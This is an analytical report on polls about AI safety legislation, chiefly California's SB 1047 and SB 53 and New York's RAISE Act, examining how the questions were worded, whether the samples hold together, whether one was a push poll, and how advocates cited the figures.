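Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, was the one way the July text might have affected a smaller company. A company that fine-tuned a covered model took on a developer's duties if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the division could have changed from 2027. The text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, so falling computing prices might have brought in more companies over time. But if 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, fine-tuning at the threshold would have cost about $30 million, which few people would associate with a small startup. The August amendments exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning.

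The question fairly described the largest fines as "tens of millions of dollars", but it misstated which companies could be fined and for what. A developer could have been fined for breaching duties in the bill, such as adding reasonable safeguards, and the Attorney General would have had to seek the fine in court. The division would have issued guidance, and the bill did not make it an offence to ignore a bureaucrat's order.

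The bill's defenders also simplified this point. The American Prospect replied to the Chamber that the Attorney General could sue only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Wiener added that limit on fines in the August amendments, after the interviews had ended. The July text allowed fines for violations that had hurt nobody.

The claim that companies would leave was a prediction, which the question attributed to "some", and some people did make it. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024) cites an analysis in which the consultancy Encina Advisors concluded that substantial parts of the state's AI-related industries would close or move away. But The American Prospect noted that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, so companies could not have avoided it by moving their head offices elsewhere.

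A pollster could reasonably include the argument about jobs. AIPI's July question included it alongside the supporters' case, and respondents still favored the bill by a large margin. The Chamber's result is therefore probably due less to that argument than to the poll's omission of the case for the bill and its inaccurate account of who would pay.

Denise Davis, replying for the Chamber, told The American Prospect that the question came directly from language in the bill and highlighted its financial penalties. The agency and the penalties were in the bill, but the pollster added the "small startup companies" facing those penalties. The bill's opening findings mention startups, but as businesses that should have access to computing power.

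Rosenblatt also wrote in the memo that voters expressed "great concern" that SB 1047 might hamper innovation and hurt jobs, a conclusion the published answers do not support. None of the five questions asked whether voters had that concern. It appeared in the text they read before giving their view of the bill.

### Whether it was a push poll

Wiener called the Chamber's wording a "manipulative push poll question" about "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored SB 1047, called the poll "questionable at best and devious at worst" and noted that it still had not produced a majority against the bill. Both had an obvious interest in discrediting the poll. The Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill was nearly as harsh, calling the question "really badly biased", and was surprised that it had produced only 46 per cent opposition. The Chamber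 made matters worse by getting the poll into Politico's California newsletter before publishing the full results.

Pollsters use the term "push poll" more narrowly than people do in political arguments. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) uses it for telemarketing disguised as a survey. The callers want to persuade voters and have little interest in their answers. They often contact many thousands of people, ask only one or a few questions about a single candidate or issue, and hide who they are. In Roll Call's *Please Don't Call It a Push Poll* (2017), the Democratic pollster Mark Mellman says the profession has long agreed on what the term covers, and lists condemnations of the practice by several professional bodies from 1995 onwards.

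By that definition, the Chamber's survey was not a push poll. Bold Decision identified itself as the pollster, asked about AI more generally, and published its wording. Influencing 1,005 people would have achieved almost nothing in a state with more than 22 million registered voters, especially since the respondents had no vote on the bill. If the Chamber hoped to persuade anyone, it was the legislators and governor who would read the result.

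The survey looks more like what AAPOR calls message testing, in which a campaign finds out how people respond to its arguments. This is a legitimate use of polling, and the questions may be as blunt as campaign advertisements, but AAPOR still expects such surveys to treat respondents fairly and avoid false or misleading statements. The claim about small startups falls short of that standard. The presentation was also a problem, because the 46 per cent of voters who opposed SB 1047 did so after reading a hostile description of it. The memo mentions that voters had been "presented information", but its heading reports only that 46 per cent opposed the bill.

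### A question written with a critic

AIPI's own polls had also faced complaints of bias. An October 2024 opinion piece in The Guardian noted that opponents dismissed the earlier favourable surveys because groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or conducted them. AIPI therefore wrote the questions for its September poll with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who supported AI development and was sceptical of regulating it. Transformer's 2025 article *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* calls Ball a prominent critic of SB 1047 who had recently left a job as a White House AI adviser.

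The poll covered 1,018 likely voters on 13 and 14 September. The AI Policy Institute published the main question in full. Respondents read that SB 1047 would require developers of large AI models to follow safety protocols, conduct audits and certify their compliance. They also read that the bill would create a state board to regulate these models and allow the Attorney General to sue over violations. The question then presented opponents' fears that the bill would centralise power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which opponents considered essential for competition and safety research. Supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons came last.

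This description was much more accurate than the Chamber's, though it exaggerated the board's role. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed, the Government Operations Agency would write the regulations updating which models the law covered, and the board would approve them. The error made the bill sound slightly more intrusive than it was, so it is unlikely to have inflated support.

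The choice of arguments may have helped the bill more. The danger to open-source AI mattered a great deal to critics who worked in technology, but it is an abstract worry for most voters. The main question left out the opponents' simpler argument, that the bill would cost California jobs and companies. It also put the supporters' argument last, whereas AIPI's July question ended with the opponents'. The change in order probably had little effect, if any, since support was only three points higher than in July.

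Sixty-two per cent of respondents supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it, with majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans in favour. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose post on the bill drew on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, also reported strong support among tech workers.

### How the lead shrank

AIPI also asked respondents which side they agreed with more, once after setting out further arguments and once after naming prominent people and organisations on each side. The bill's lead was smaller on both questions.

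| Question, September 2024 | For the bill | Against | Lead | Democrats for | Independents for | Republicans for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose SB 1047 | 62% | 25% | 37 | 68% | 58% | 53% |
| Which side's arguments are better | 54% | 28% | 26 | 61% | Not in release | 46% |
| Which side, with backers and critics named | 48% | 33% | 15 | 50% | 45% | 47% |

In the question on arguments, opponents said that the bill could concentrate power in the industry, that AI laws should address current harms, and that the federal government should handle long-term risks. Support was eight points lower than on the main question, but opposition was only three points higher. Most of the people who stopped supporting the bill became unsure.

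When AIPI named the two camps, its list of supporters included most of the legislature, the *Los Angeles Times*, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and a large union. Its list of critics included Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor London Breed, academic and civil society organisations, and many AI startups and investors. Democratic support was 11 points lower than on the question about arguments, while Republican support was one point higher. Pelosi and Breed are Democrats, and Musk was by then backing Donald Trump for president, so some respondents may have been following politicians they trusted.

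The names may not explain the whole change, because this question also added critics' arguments that the bill was vague and burdensome, would stifle innovation and could disproportionately hurt startups and smaller companies. A split sample would have separated the two effects.

The form of the question also changed. Someone can support a bill and still think its opponents have the better argument about open-source software or federal power, so the fall from 62 to 48 per cent does not mean that 14 per cent of voters turned against SB 1047. It does suggest that much of the support was tentative. A real campaign against the bill would have repeated the critics' names and arguments for weeks.

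AIPI tested one of those arguments separately, and it did poorly. Fifty-four per cent of respondents were more worried about bad actors using AI for malicious purposes, and 31 per cent about power becoming concentrated in large technology companies and closed AI models.

### State or federal action

The two polls' results also seem to conflict on whether California should regulate AI. Bold Decision asked where policies for safe and responsible AI were "best addressed", and 51 per cent chose the federal level and 25 per cent the state level, while 24 per cent were not sure. In the jointly written poll, 47 per cent thought California should take the lead if Congress did not act, while 34 per cent thought only the federal government should regulate AI, to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

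These answers are compatible, because a voter can prefer one national law and still want California to act while there isn't one. If the two samples held similar views, at least a third of the people who preferred federal policy did not insist on leaving AI to the federal government. Rosenblatt's memo concludes that Californians want the federal government, not California, to set AI policies. That goes further than its question allows, because respondents were not asked what the state should do if Congress failed to act.

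Question order may also have affected the answers. Bold Decision's respondents had just read about state bureaucrats fining startups when they were asked about state policy, so the question's lead-in was not neutral. The jointly written question gave a reason to favour each side, but its condition about Congress made state action easier to accept. That condition is still useful for judging a state bill, since Congress had not passed a comparable law.

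### What joint drafting can fix

In both the Chamber's poll and the sponsors' surveys, the most serious fault is that one side wrote the description alone. Writing the questions with an opponent addresses this, because Ball could object to a misleading summary or a weak version of the critics' case before anyone saw the results. The joint poll's 62 to 25 per cent is therefore a better estimate of how Californians responded to a fair summary than the Chamber's 28 per cent or the 77 per cent that a sponsor's poll found in May. But Ball was only one of many critics, and the Chamber would probably have insisted on mentioning jobs in the main question.

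Writing the poll jointly did not improve its sample. AIPI recruited respondents through online panels and interviewed them only in English, although California has many Spanish-speaking voters. It weighted the answers by education, gender, race, survey engagement and 2020 vote, but the release does not list age among the weighting variables. The usual caution about opt-in panels applies to the stated margin of ±3.5 points.

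The bill was probably also still unfamiliar to most people. Bold Decision asked how much respondents had heard about AI in general, but neither its memo nor AIPI's release reports how many had heard of SB 1047. The lead shrank, as one would expect if many people were forming a view as they read.

AIPI's release called the result a "decisive majority" for the bill and quoted no comment from Ball. In an essay after the veto, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, Ball wrote that, given "public sentiment about AI" and politicians' eagerness to regulate, safety advocates might find it easiest to join unions and other critics of AI in a broad campaign against the technology. Ball hoped they would instead split SB 1047 into smaller parts, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements, and expected that serious work on any one of these would produce "something sensible".

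## The May 2025 New York poll on the RAISE Act

The polling firm Beacon Research surveyed 1,002 registered New York voters online about the RAISE Act from 15 to 20 May 2025, while the bill was before the legislature. Matthew Shelter, the firm's head, reported in *84% of New Yorkers Support RAISE Act; Hochul’s Approval Surges* (2025) that 84 per cent supported the bill and 8 per cent opposed it.

The table gives Beacon's results by party, region and race. The right-hand column shows each group's share of New York's registered voters, which the Marist Poll estimated in a separate survey in April 2025. Readers can use those shares to check whether Beacon's figures are consistent with each other.

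| Group | Support for the RAISE Act (Beacon) | Share of registered voters (Marist) |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 87% | 49% |
| Republicans | 82% | 24% |
| Unaffiliated | 71% | 26% |
| New York City | 87% | 37% |
| Suburbs | 82% | 25% |
| Upstate | 83% | 38% |
| White | 90% | 60% |
| Black | 97% | 13% |
| Hispanic | 79% | 15% |
| Other races | Not published | 12% |

Beacon also asked whether the bill would make families safer. Sixty per cent of respondents believed it would, and 9 per cent thought it wouldn't. Sixty-four per cent said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported the bill, and 4 per cent said they would be less likely.

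### The missing client and questionnaire

Shelter's article appeared on 9 June on Empire Report, a New York political news site. The legislature passed the bill on 12 June, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigned for it. A note at the end of the article labels it "sponsored content", so someone probably paid to publish it. Shelter does not name that person or a client for the survey. The money could have come from a group that wanted the bill to pass, or from Beacon itself, since publicizing a striking result would help advertise its polling.

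In an article plainly meant to persuade legislators, Shelter told them that backing the bill "pays political dividends" with voters. Shelter had also worked for years with the Assembly Democrats' campaign committee, and Alex Bores, who introduced the bill, is a Democrat. That work is a reason to treat the article as advocacy, though it does not show who paid for the poll.

The origins of an earlier poll on the same site were clearer. Tech:NYC's *TWO OUT OF THREE NEW YORKERS SUPPORT EMPIRE AI PROJECT* (2024) reports that 67 per cent of 1,008 voters surveyed supported a state plan for an AI computing centre in Buffalo and 16 per cent opposed it. Tech:NYC represents technology companies, and its name was on the article, so readers could allow for its interest in the result.

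Beacon does not appear to have published its questionnaire either, so Shelter's description of the bill is the best guide to what respondents heard.

### What the 84 per cent measures

Shelter described the RAISE Act as requiring companies developing the most advanced AI systems to test them before release for catastrophic risks, such as disruptions to the power grid and automated criminal activity. If the tests revealed serious threats, the companies would have to add reasonable safeguards "or be held accountable by the Attorney General".

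Shelter's description closely resembles David Binder Research's question about SB 1047. Pollsters often reuse their survey wording when they write up the results, and the resemblance makes that more likely here. Beacon's respondents probably heard something close to this description, though the question could have been longer, shorter or better balanced. If it matched the article, it was a leading question, as Binder's was.

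Shelter does not mention publishing safety plans or reporting incidents, the main duties in the law New York eventually adopted. The article also leaves out the yearly audits, whistleblower protections and the size of the fines, all of which were in the bill in mid-May.

The bill's sponsors emphasised other parts of it. Around the time of the poll, Bores and Andrew Gounardes, its State Senate sponsor, wrote in *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now* that the bill would hold companies to their own commitments, make their management of severe risks more transparent and protect whistleblowers. Both accounts were fair to parts of the text, but a voter who read only the sponsors' piece might have thought the RAISE Act was a disclosure law, and one who read only Shelter's would have thought it was a law on product testing.

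The 84 per cent is therefore decent evidence that New Yorkers like the idea of compulsory testing for powerful AI, with safeguards where the tests find danger and the Attorney General enforcing the rules. It does not measure support for transparency requirements. Most people who want companies to test and fix their models probably wouldn't object to a published safety plan, but some may regard it as a poor substitute for a compulsory test, and Beacon's figures cannot show how many.

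### Checking the sample against Siena and Marist

A poll with an unknown sponsor can still have a sound sample, and one way to check is to compare its results on a familiar question with an independent pollster's. Siena Research Institute's *Siena College New York State Poll* (2025) suits this comparison because its interviews ran from 12 to 15 May, ending the day Beacon's began. Siena reached 805 registered voters by phone, text message and online panel, and weighted the results to match party registration.

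In Siena's poll, 50 per cent of voters approved of Governor Hochul's performance and 46 per cent disapproved. In Beacon's, 54 per cent approved and 41 per cent disapproved. The four-point difference in approval is within the margin of error for comparing the two polls, which is about ±5.5 points (Siena's own margin was ±4.3 and Beacon's was ±3.5). Hochul's net approval was nine points higher in Beacon's poll, which is also within the margin for that comparison, about ±11 points.

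Beacon and Siena differed by less than pollsters sometimes do on Governor Hochul's approval. In April, Siena found that 48 per cent approved of her and 45 per cent disapproved, while the Marist Poll found 40 per cent approving and 47 per cent disapproving among registered voters.

Beacon's sample may still have included slightly too many Democrats, but this would hardly affect the result on the RAISE Act. Support was only five points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, so even if 10 of every 100 respondents were Democrats in place of Republicans, total support would be only half a point too high. The five-point gap is also within its margin of error, about ±6 points if the sample had Marist's mix of parties.

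Beacon called its ±3.5 points a "credibility interval", a term some pollsters prefer for non-random online samples. Shelter does not explain where the respondents came from or how Beacon weighted their answers. The interval is slightly wider than it would be for a simple random sample, presumably because of weighting.

### Whether the subgroup figures add up

If Beacon's sample resembled the electorate, averaging each group's support, weighted by its share of voters, should give about 84 per cent. The average across the three regions is almost exactly that.

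The party figures imply total support of about 82 per cent, and rounding cannot explain the two-point gap from the reported 84 per cent. If unaffiliated voters made up 26 per cent of the sample and 71 per cent of them supported the bill, total support could not have exceeded about 83 per cent even if all the other respondents had been Democrats. With two Democrats for every Republican, as in Marist's figures, total support could have reached 84 per cent only if about 9 per cent of the sample were unaffiliated, or at most 16 per cent allowing for rounding.

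Beacon may have asked people which party they felt closer to, instead of how they were registered. Many unaffiliated voters lean towards a party, so that question would have moved them into the Democratic and Republican groups and left perhaps 90 people in the unaffiliated group. The margin of error on that group's 71 per cent would then be at least ±9 points.

The racial figures are harder to reconcile. White, Black and Hispanic voters together contribute 78.5 points to the total:

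(0.60 × 90) + (0.13 × 97) + (0.15 × 79) = 54.0 + 12.6 + 11.9 = 78.5

The other 12 per cent of voters, a group that includes Asian Americans, would have to supply the remaining 5.5 points, so their support would be about 46 per cent (5.5 ÷ 0.12). Rounding in the published figures could put it anywhere from 38 to 54 per cent, still far below every other group in the poll. That would be surprising, because Asian American and Pacific Islander voters were the racial group most in favour of SB 1047 in Binder's survey.

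An unusual mix of respondents does not convincingly explain the 84 per cent total. If Black voters made up 13 per cent of the sample and the "other" group matched Hispanic voters at 79 per cent, white respondents would have to be only about a quarter of the sample to produce that total. Beacon would have had to underrepresent the state's white voters by more than half and then fail to correct for it.

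An error in one of the published percentages is more likely. If white support was about 83 per cent, for example, support in the remaining group would be a believable 81 per cent. That would also better fit the 83 per cent support upstate, where most voters are white. Beacon might instead have left some respondents out of the racial breakdown or sorted them unusually. Without the full tables, there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

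These problems are a good reason not to rely on the subgroup figures, especially the 90 per cent for white voters and the 71 per cent for unaffiliated voters. They matter less for the overall total. Weighted by Marist's shares, the party figures suggest a total of about 82 per cent, and the racial figures suggest about 88 per cent if the unreported group answered like Hispanic voters. The published total lies between the two, and any of the three would be a large majority.

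### How 84 per cent compares with other popular measures

State measures that sound sensible and seem to cost respondents nothing often get support in the low to mid 80s. In Siena's May poll, 82 per cent of voters supported a "click to cancel" rule, which would make subscriptions easier to end, and 5 per cent opposed it. Support was 86 per cent among Democrats, 76 per cent among Republicans and 79 per cent among independents. Free breakfast and lunch for every public school student had 81 per cent support overall, but only 64 per cent among Republicans.

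Beacon found similar support for another proposal in March 2026, when 86 per cent of the voters it surveyed backed Hochul's plan to reduce car insurance rates. That poll also appeared as sponsored content, this time in amNewYork, where the writer called the figure "so lopsided it barely looks real".

Siena had no client to please and found nearly the same support for click to cancel as Beacon found for the RAISE Act, which makes it less likely that Beacon inflated its numbers for its clients. Siena's question also didn't mention any cost to businesses, so both polls measured the appeal of an idea without its drawbacks. New Yorkers seem to have responded to Beacon's description of the RAISE Act much as they respond to a popular consumer protection.

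### How firm the support was

Answers to the question about family safety suggest that some of the support was mild. The bill was supported by 84 per cent of voters, but 60 per cent thought it would make families safer, so at least 24 per cent of voters, or more than a quarter of the bill's supporters, backed it without expecting that benefit. Many of them may have seen it as a reasonable precaution without feeling strongly about it.

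Only 8 per cent of respondents in Beacon's poll neither supported nor opposed the RAISE Act, although most had probably never heard of it. In June 2026, Siena asked about a one-year moratorium on data centres that the legislature had recently passed. WXXI News (2026) reported that Republicans thought the moratorium would be good for New York by 40 to 27 per cent, and independents by 40 to 24. About a third of each group had no view either way, even though the measure was in the news. The two questions are not directly comparable, because Siena asked about the effect on the state. Still, the low number of undecided voters in Beacon's poll is easier to explain if its description of the Act made support the obvious answer.

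Beacon's 64 per cent result on candidates is weaker evidence than Shelter made it sound, and mostly confirms that respondents liked the bill. People who have just endorsed a bill will naturally say they would prefer a candidate who agrees with them, but when they vote they weigh that bill against taxes, crime and party loyalty. When AIPI asked Californians a similar question about SB 1047, 47 per cent said it would make no difference to their vote.

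Beacon's interviews also ended before the main advertising campaign against the RAISE Act began. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that the American Innovators Network, an industry group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had spent more than $100,000 since the beginning of June on digital ads about the RAISE Act and other New York bills. The group's Google ads against the RAISE Act had appeared more than six million times by early October, though many people would have seen them repeatedly.

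American Innovators Network's campaign page, *PROTECT NEW YORK’S TECH ECONOMY*, claims that hundreds of thousands of jobs were at risk and that the bill would crush small startups and drive businesses out of the state. It also claims that "every startup will eventually be covered", because the $100 million threshold counted spending over a company's whole life. This was an exaggeration, because the threshold did count cumulative spending, but only on computing power for frontier models, which most startups never train. Exaggerated arguments can still be effective, and support for SB 1047 was lower in polls that included the case against it. Nobody appears to have tested these arguments on New York voters.

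### How supporters used the figure

The 84 per cent figure was soon cited without the description of the bill that respondents had been given. The clearest example is Care2's petition *Ask Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act*, written after the legislature passed the bill. Its introduction repeats Shelter's account of testing, safeguards and the Attorney General almost word for word, but the letter for signature describes a milder bill that "simply requires" the largest developers to publish and follow safety protocols and report major incidents. Both cite the 84 per cent as support for "the bill's goals".

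In early October, about a week after Newsom signed SB 53, Transformer repeated the claim that 84 per cent of New Yorkers backed the legislation. It did not name the pollster or explain what respondents had been told. The same article called the RAISE Act "primarily a transparency bill", so a reader would reasonably have concluded that 84 per cent of New Yorkers supported a transparency bill, which is not what Beacon had found.

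Some of the main appeals in the last weeks before the signing did not cite the poll figure. On 14 November, Bores and Wayne Spence, who led a union of public employees, compared the bill to building codes and asbestos inspections in *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI* (Bores and Spence, 2025), but did not mention polling. A letter to Hochul from more than 150 parents, which The Tech Oversight Project (2025) helped to organise, did not use the figure either. The parents asked her to sign the bill as passed, and described its testing duties and its reliance on "transparency rather than prescriptive mandates".

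They sent the letter on 12 December, a day after Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported on Hochul's proposed rewrite. Legislators won back some stronger provisions, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). But the separate duty to add safeguards was still gone, so Shelter's description no longer fitted the bill.

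The sponsors' announcement of the signing, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), does not cite the poll, and neither does the statement The Tech Oversight Project issued the next day. Supporters therefore seem to have used the 84 per cent figure in a misleading way mainly in the summer and autumn, when they cited it in support of a bill they described as being about transparency. There is little sign that they used it to claim public approval for the rewritten law.

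Such a claim would have been hard to defend, because the rewrite had both weakened the bill and added the new state office. Bores and Gounardes had earlier presented the lack of a new regulator as one of the bill's merits, and the parents had assured Hochul in their letter that the bill "does not create a new bureaucracy". Voters may well approve of the office, but in AIPI's July 2024 poll a similar body was the part of SB 1047 that Republicans liked least. The rewrite also dropped the whistleblower protections that the sponsors had advertised. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that New York probably left them out because its existing protections may already cover AI workers.

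### Other polling in New York

Beacon's poll appears to be the only published one that asked New Yorkers about the RAISE Act before Hochul signed it. The American Innovators Network's page responds to each of the supporters' arguments but cites no survey of its own. In California, the Chamber of Commerce promoted a hostile poll on SB 1047 within weeks of the final vote. Opponents in New York may have commissioned a poll and withheld it because they disliked the results, or decided that they needed to persuade only Hochul once the legislature had voted.

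Independent polling on AI in New York has mostly covered broader questions. In Siena Research Institute's *NY Split on Pros and Cons of AI*, from April 2026, 43 per cent of residents said AI's disadvantages were too great, while 37 per cent said the advantages outweighed them. Two-thirds used AI chatbots. Unless opinion changed a great deal in the year between Beacon's survey and Siena's, many of the RAISE Act's supporters must have used AI and thought it did more good than harm.

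## What Californians were asked about AI while SB 53 was before the legislature

No known poll named SB 53 or described its main requirements while the bill was before the California legislature. The bill's three sponsors do not seem to have released such a poll, and neither does AIPI, which had polled Californians on SB 1047 at least four times in 2024. A group on either side may have polled privately or published figures that attracted little notice.

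In 2024, Economic Security Project Action released its national poll on SB 1047 less than two weeks before Newsom's deadline to act on the bill. A similar poll probably seemed less useful a year later. Newsom had convened the expert group whose recommendations SB 53 set out to implement, and a California Assembly analysis described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach". Opponents mostly lobbied against it in private, according to Transformer. Until July the bill was also much narrower, mainly protecting whistleblowers and planning a public computing cluster. On 9 July, Wiener announced a wider version that would promote transparency across the industry, according to a release from Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors.

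Three broader surveys asked Californians about AI between April and August 2025. TechEquity, an advocacy group, commissioned the earliest and summarised it in *How Californians Feel About AI* (2025). Diffusion.Au, the research firm that led the work, gives a longer account in *California AI Compass*. *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) reports on a YouGov survey for the California programme of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The news outlet POLITICO ran the last of the three with the Citrin Center and the Possibility Lab, two research centres at the University of California, Berkeley. Its AI results appeared in *California Republicans trust tech companies as much as Trump on AI* (2025).

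| Survey | Interviews in 2025 | Respondents | Stated margin | SB 53 at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechEquity | 29 April to 8 May | 1,400 adults | ±3.1 | No transparency duties yet |
| Klaus and colleagues | 27 June to 24 July | 1,601 adults | ±3.4 | Wiener announced them partway through |
| POLITICO poll | 28 July to 12 August | 1,445 registered voters | ±2.6 | Transparency duties in the bill |

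TechEquity had an interest in the results. Its sister organisation, TechEquity Action, supported SB 53, according to the California Assembly. Diffusion.Au wrote its report partly to advise campaigners, and identified the groups that were "our best bet for building momentum". The MacArthur Foundation says in *People in California Want Strong Laws Governing AI* that it supported the study. The Omidyar Network, another philanthropic funder, supported the Carnegie survey, but Carnegie's team decided the questions.

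The true margins of error of the two surveys are probably closer together than the table suggests. POLITICO's ±2.6 points is what the standard formula gives for 1,445 people with no allowance for weighting. Carnegie's ±3.4 points seems to allow for weighting, and implies that its 1,601 interviews were about as precise as 830 equally weighted ones.

### Safety tests and a plan to prevent harm

One statement in the Carnegie survey came close to describing SB 53 and held that the government should make AI companies run safety tests on their most advanced systems and "provide a detailed plan" for preventing harm. Klaus and colleagues found that 77 per cent of Californians agreed with it, and 57 per cent agreed strongly.

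The second half of that statement resembles SB 53's central duty, although "provide" could mean sending a confidential document to a regulator. The first half goes further than the law, which lets companies decide on their own tests. Someone who cared only about compulsory testing would still have agreed. The statement also fits SB 1047 at least as well as SB 53, and "the government" could mean the federal or the state government.

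The format probably raised the figure too. Respondents were asked whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement that mentioned no drawbacks, and some people tend to agree with survey statements whatever they say. Still, no more than 23 per cent did not agree, including people with no opinion. A majority of Californians would very likely have supported SB 53 if a pollster had described it in similar terms. The result is much weaker evidence of how they would have responded after hearing the industry's objections.

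Klaus and colleagues do not give a party split for this statement, but they do for a vaguer one, that making AI safe for public use needs a nationwide effort across civil society, industry, government and universities. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans agreed. Few people in either party have much reason to object to a nationwide effort, so the result is weak evidence of how Republicans would view a legal duty on companies.

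The age results for that statement contain an error. According to the report, 97 per cent of people aged 45 and over and 69 per cent of younger people agreed strongly, yet only 67 per cent of all adults agreed at all. The overall figure cannot be lower than those for both age groups. The error does not affect the 77 per cent, but it is a reason to be careful with the survey's smaller breakdowns.

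The surveys seem to conflict on whether Californians would accept safety frameworks that developers write themselves. In the Carnegie survey, 72 per cent agreed that organisations investing in AI should help establish guidelines for its safe and responsible use, but Diffusion.Au concluded that Californians do not trust the industry to "co-write the guardrails". The surveys may have measured different things, since people can think that AI companies have a responsibility to help with safety rules and still worry about how much influence they would have. Neither survey seems to have included a question on whether a company's own plan is good enough if the company must publish and follow it, which is the main question SB 53's design raises.

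### Party differences in the Carnegie survey

Two of Carnegie's other questions were about whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster, which were also part of SB 53. The table gives the percentage in favour of each policy or statement.

| Carnegie survey, June and July 2025 | All | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require safety tests and a plan to prevent harm | 77 | Not published | Not published | Unknown |
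| Protect whistleblowers at technology companies | 79 | 86 | 84 | 2 |
| Protect whistleblowers, strong support only | 60 | 71 | 56 | 15 |
| Protect workers from losing their jobs to AI | 69 | 79 | 58 | 21 |
| Put safety before innovation, strong agreement only | 53 | 60 | 46 | 14 |
| Create a state-run public computing cluster | 45 | 56 | Not published | Unknown |

The whistleblower result is the best evidence in these surveys of bipartisan support for part of SB 53. Only 8 per cent of Californians opposed protecting whistleblowers. The question was about people who speak out when technology companies use AI in ways that break the law, but SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers, whether or not the company has broken a law. Protecting people who report lawbreaking is probably easier to support, so support for SB 53's protections might be somewhat lower.

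Even where Republicans were almost as likely as Democrats to agree, they were less enthusiastic. If the sample was about 45 per cent Democratic and 25 per cent Republican, the 15-point gap in strong support has a margin of error of about ±8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The two-point gap in total support could easily be zero. A pollster could describe these answers as either near-agreement between the parties or a clear difference. The choice would matter if the issue became contentious, because mild supporters are usually easier to dissuade.

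Klaus and colleagues do not say explicitly what the party results on safety and innovation measure. These results appear to count only people who strongly agreed, since they fall on either side of the 53 per cent of all adults who did. If so, just under half of Republicans strongly favoured putting safety first, and others will have agreed less firmly. Only 3 per cent of all adults strongly disagreed.

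The public computing cluster was less popular. The question described its purpose in favourable terms, as making AI "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable for all", but fewer than half of respondents supported it. More Republicans opposed it (42 per cent) than supported it. SB 53 set up a consortium to develop such a cluster, so a complete description of the bill might have appealed to Republicans less than one that mentioned only safety plans and whistleblowers. In 2024, Republican support for SB 1047 dropped by 12 points when YouGov told respondents about a similar plan.

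Klaus and colleagues also found broad support for transparency, but their questions concerned personal data. Eighty-three per cent agreed that companies should have to tell people what personal information an automated system analyses when it makes important decisions about them, for example on loans, housing or jobs. This result does not measure support for SB 53, even though the law's official name is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Office of Governor Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The disclosure respondents supported would tell people about their own treatment. A frontier developer's safety framework is a technical document that few members of the public will ever read, and its value depends on regulators, researchers and journalists using it.

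Carnegie and TechEquity both interviewed adults, including those not registered to vote. On whistleblowers, 83 per cent of registered voters were supportive, compared with 60 per cent of other adults. If other questions followed the same pattern, surveys of all adults would slightly understate support among the voters most pollsters interview about bills.

### The dangers people worried about

Californians worried more about privacy, fraud and misinformation than about the catastrophic risks that SB 53 addresses. In the Carnegie survey, 72 per cent named the loss of privacy among their biggest concerns, 65 per cent named spam or fraud, and 64 per cent named misinformation. Thirty-eight per cent named the use of AI to help build or use chemical, biological or radiological weapons, one of the main dangers the bill covers.

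The pattern was similar in TechEquity's survey. Sixty-four per cent of respondents were concerned about deepfakes, 59 per cent about disinformation and 58 per cent about privacy, compared with 40 per cent about AI manipulating financial markets and 34 per cent about it taking control of nuclear weapons.

People may worry more about fraud than about biological weapons because fraud is more likely to happen to them, and still want a law against the rarer danger. Klaus and colleagues warn that the low ranking of biological weapons could also reflect low awareness. Some of the other risks SB 53 covers ranked higher in the Carnegie survey, with 61 per cent of respondents worried about cybersecurity and 56 per cent about humans losing control of AI.

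The rankings suggest that few voters would have made SB 53 a priority. When Diffusion.Au asked which issue elected leaders should put first, 31 per cent chose inflation, 18 per cent jobs and the economy, 13 per cent threats to democracy and 9 per cent the cost of housing. A question that presented SB 53 as a bill about deepfakes or privacy would probably have attracted more interest than one about weapons, but it would have misdescribed the bill.

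### Strong laws or trust in companies

The best-known result from TechEquity's survey is that 70 per cent of Californians want strong laws on AI, but the two reports on the survey describe that answer differently. According to Diffusion.Au, these respondents said that strong laws were needed to force companies to make AI "safe and secure" because voluntary guidelines were not enough. Another 18 per cent chose the alternative, which was to trust companies to innovate responsibly without government interference. TechEquity's own report says that the 70 per cent want laws to make AI "fair" and, elsewhere, that they want safeguards against "the most common harms".

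Diffusion.Au's version is probably closer to the question, since it gives both sides of the choice. It also fits SB 53 better, because the law is about safety rather than fairness and applies to rare disasters rather than common harms. But SB 53 doesn't fully match either option, because it is a binding law with fines but leaves most safety decisions to the companies. Some of the 70 per cent might have thought it too weak to count as a strong law.

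Diffusion.Au calls the 70 per cent a bipartisan position but does not give separate figures for Democrats and Republicans. On a related point, its report says that 64 per cent of Democrats and 55 per cent of Republicans thought the benefits of AI would go mostly to the wealthiest households and corporations. Republicans can hold that view and still oppose new state laws, so these figures are a poor substitute for the missing party split.

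The report instead divides Californians into five groups by their attitudes:

| Group | Share of adults | Want strong laws | Trust companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 14% | 48% | 37% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 23% | 70% | 24% |
| Pragmatic Skeptics | 14% | 81% | 9% |
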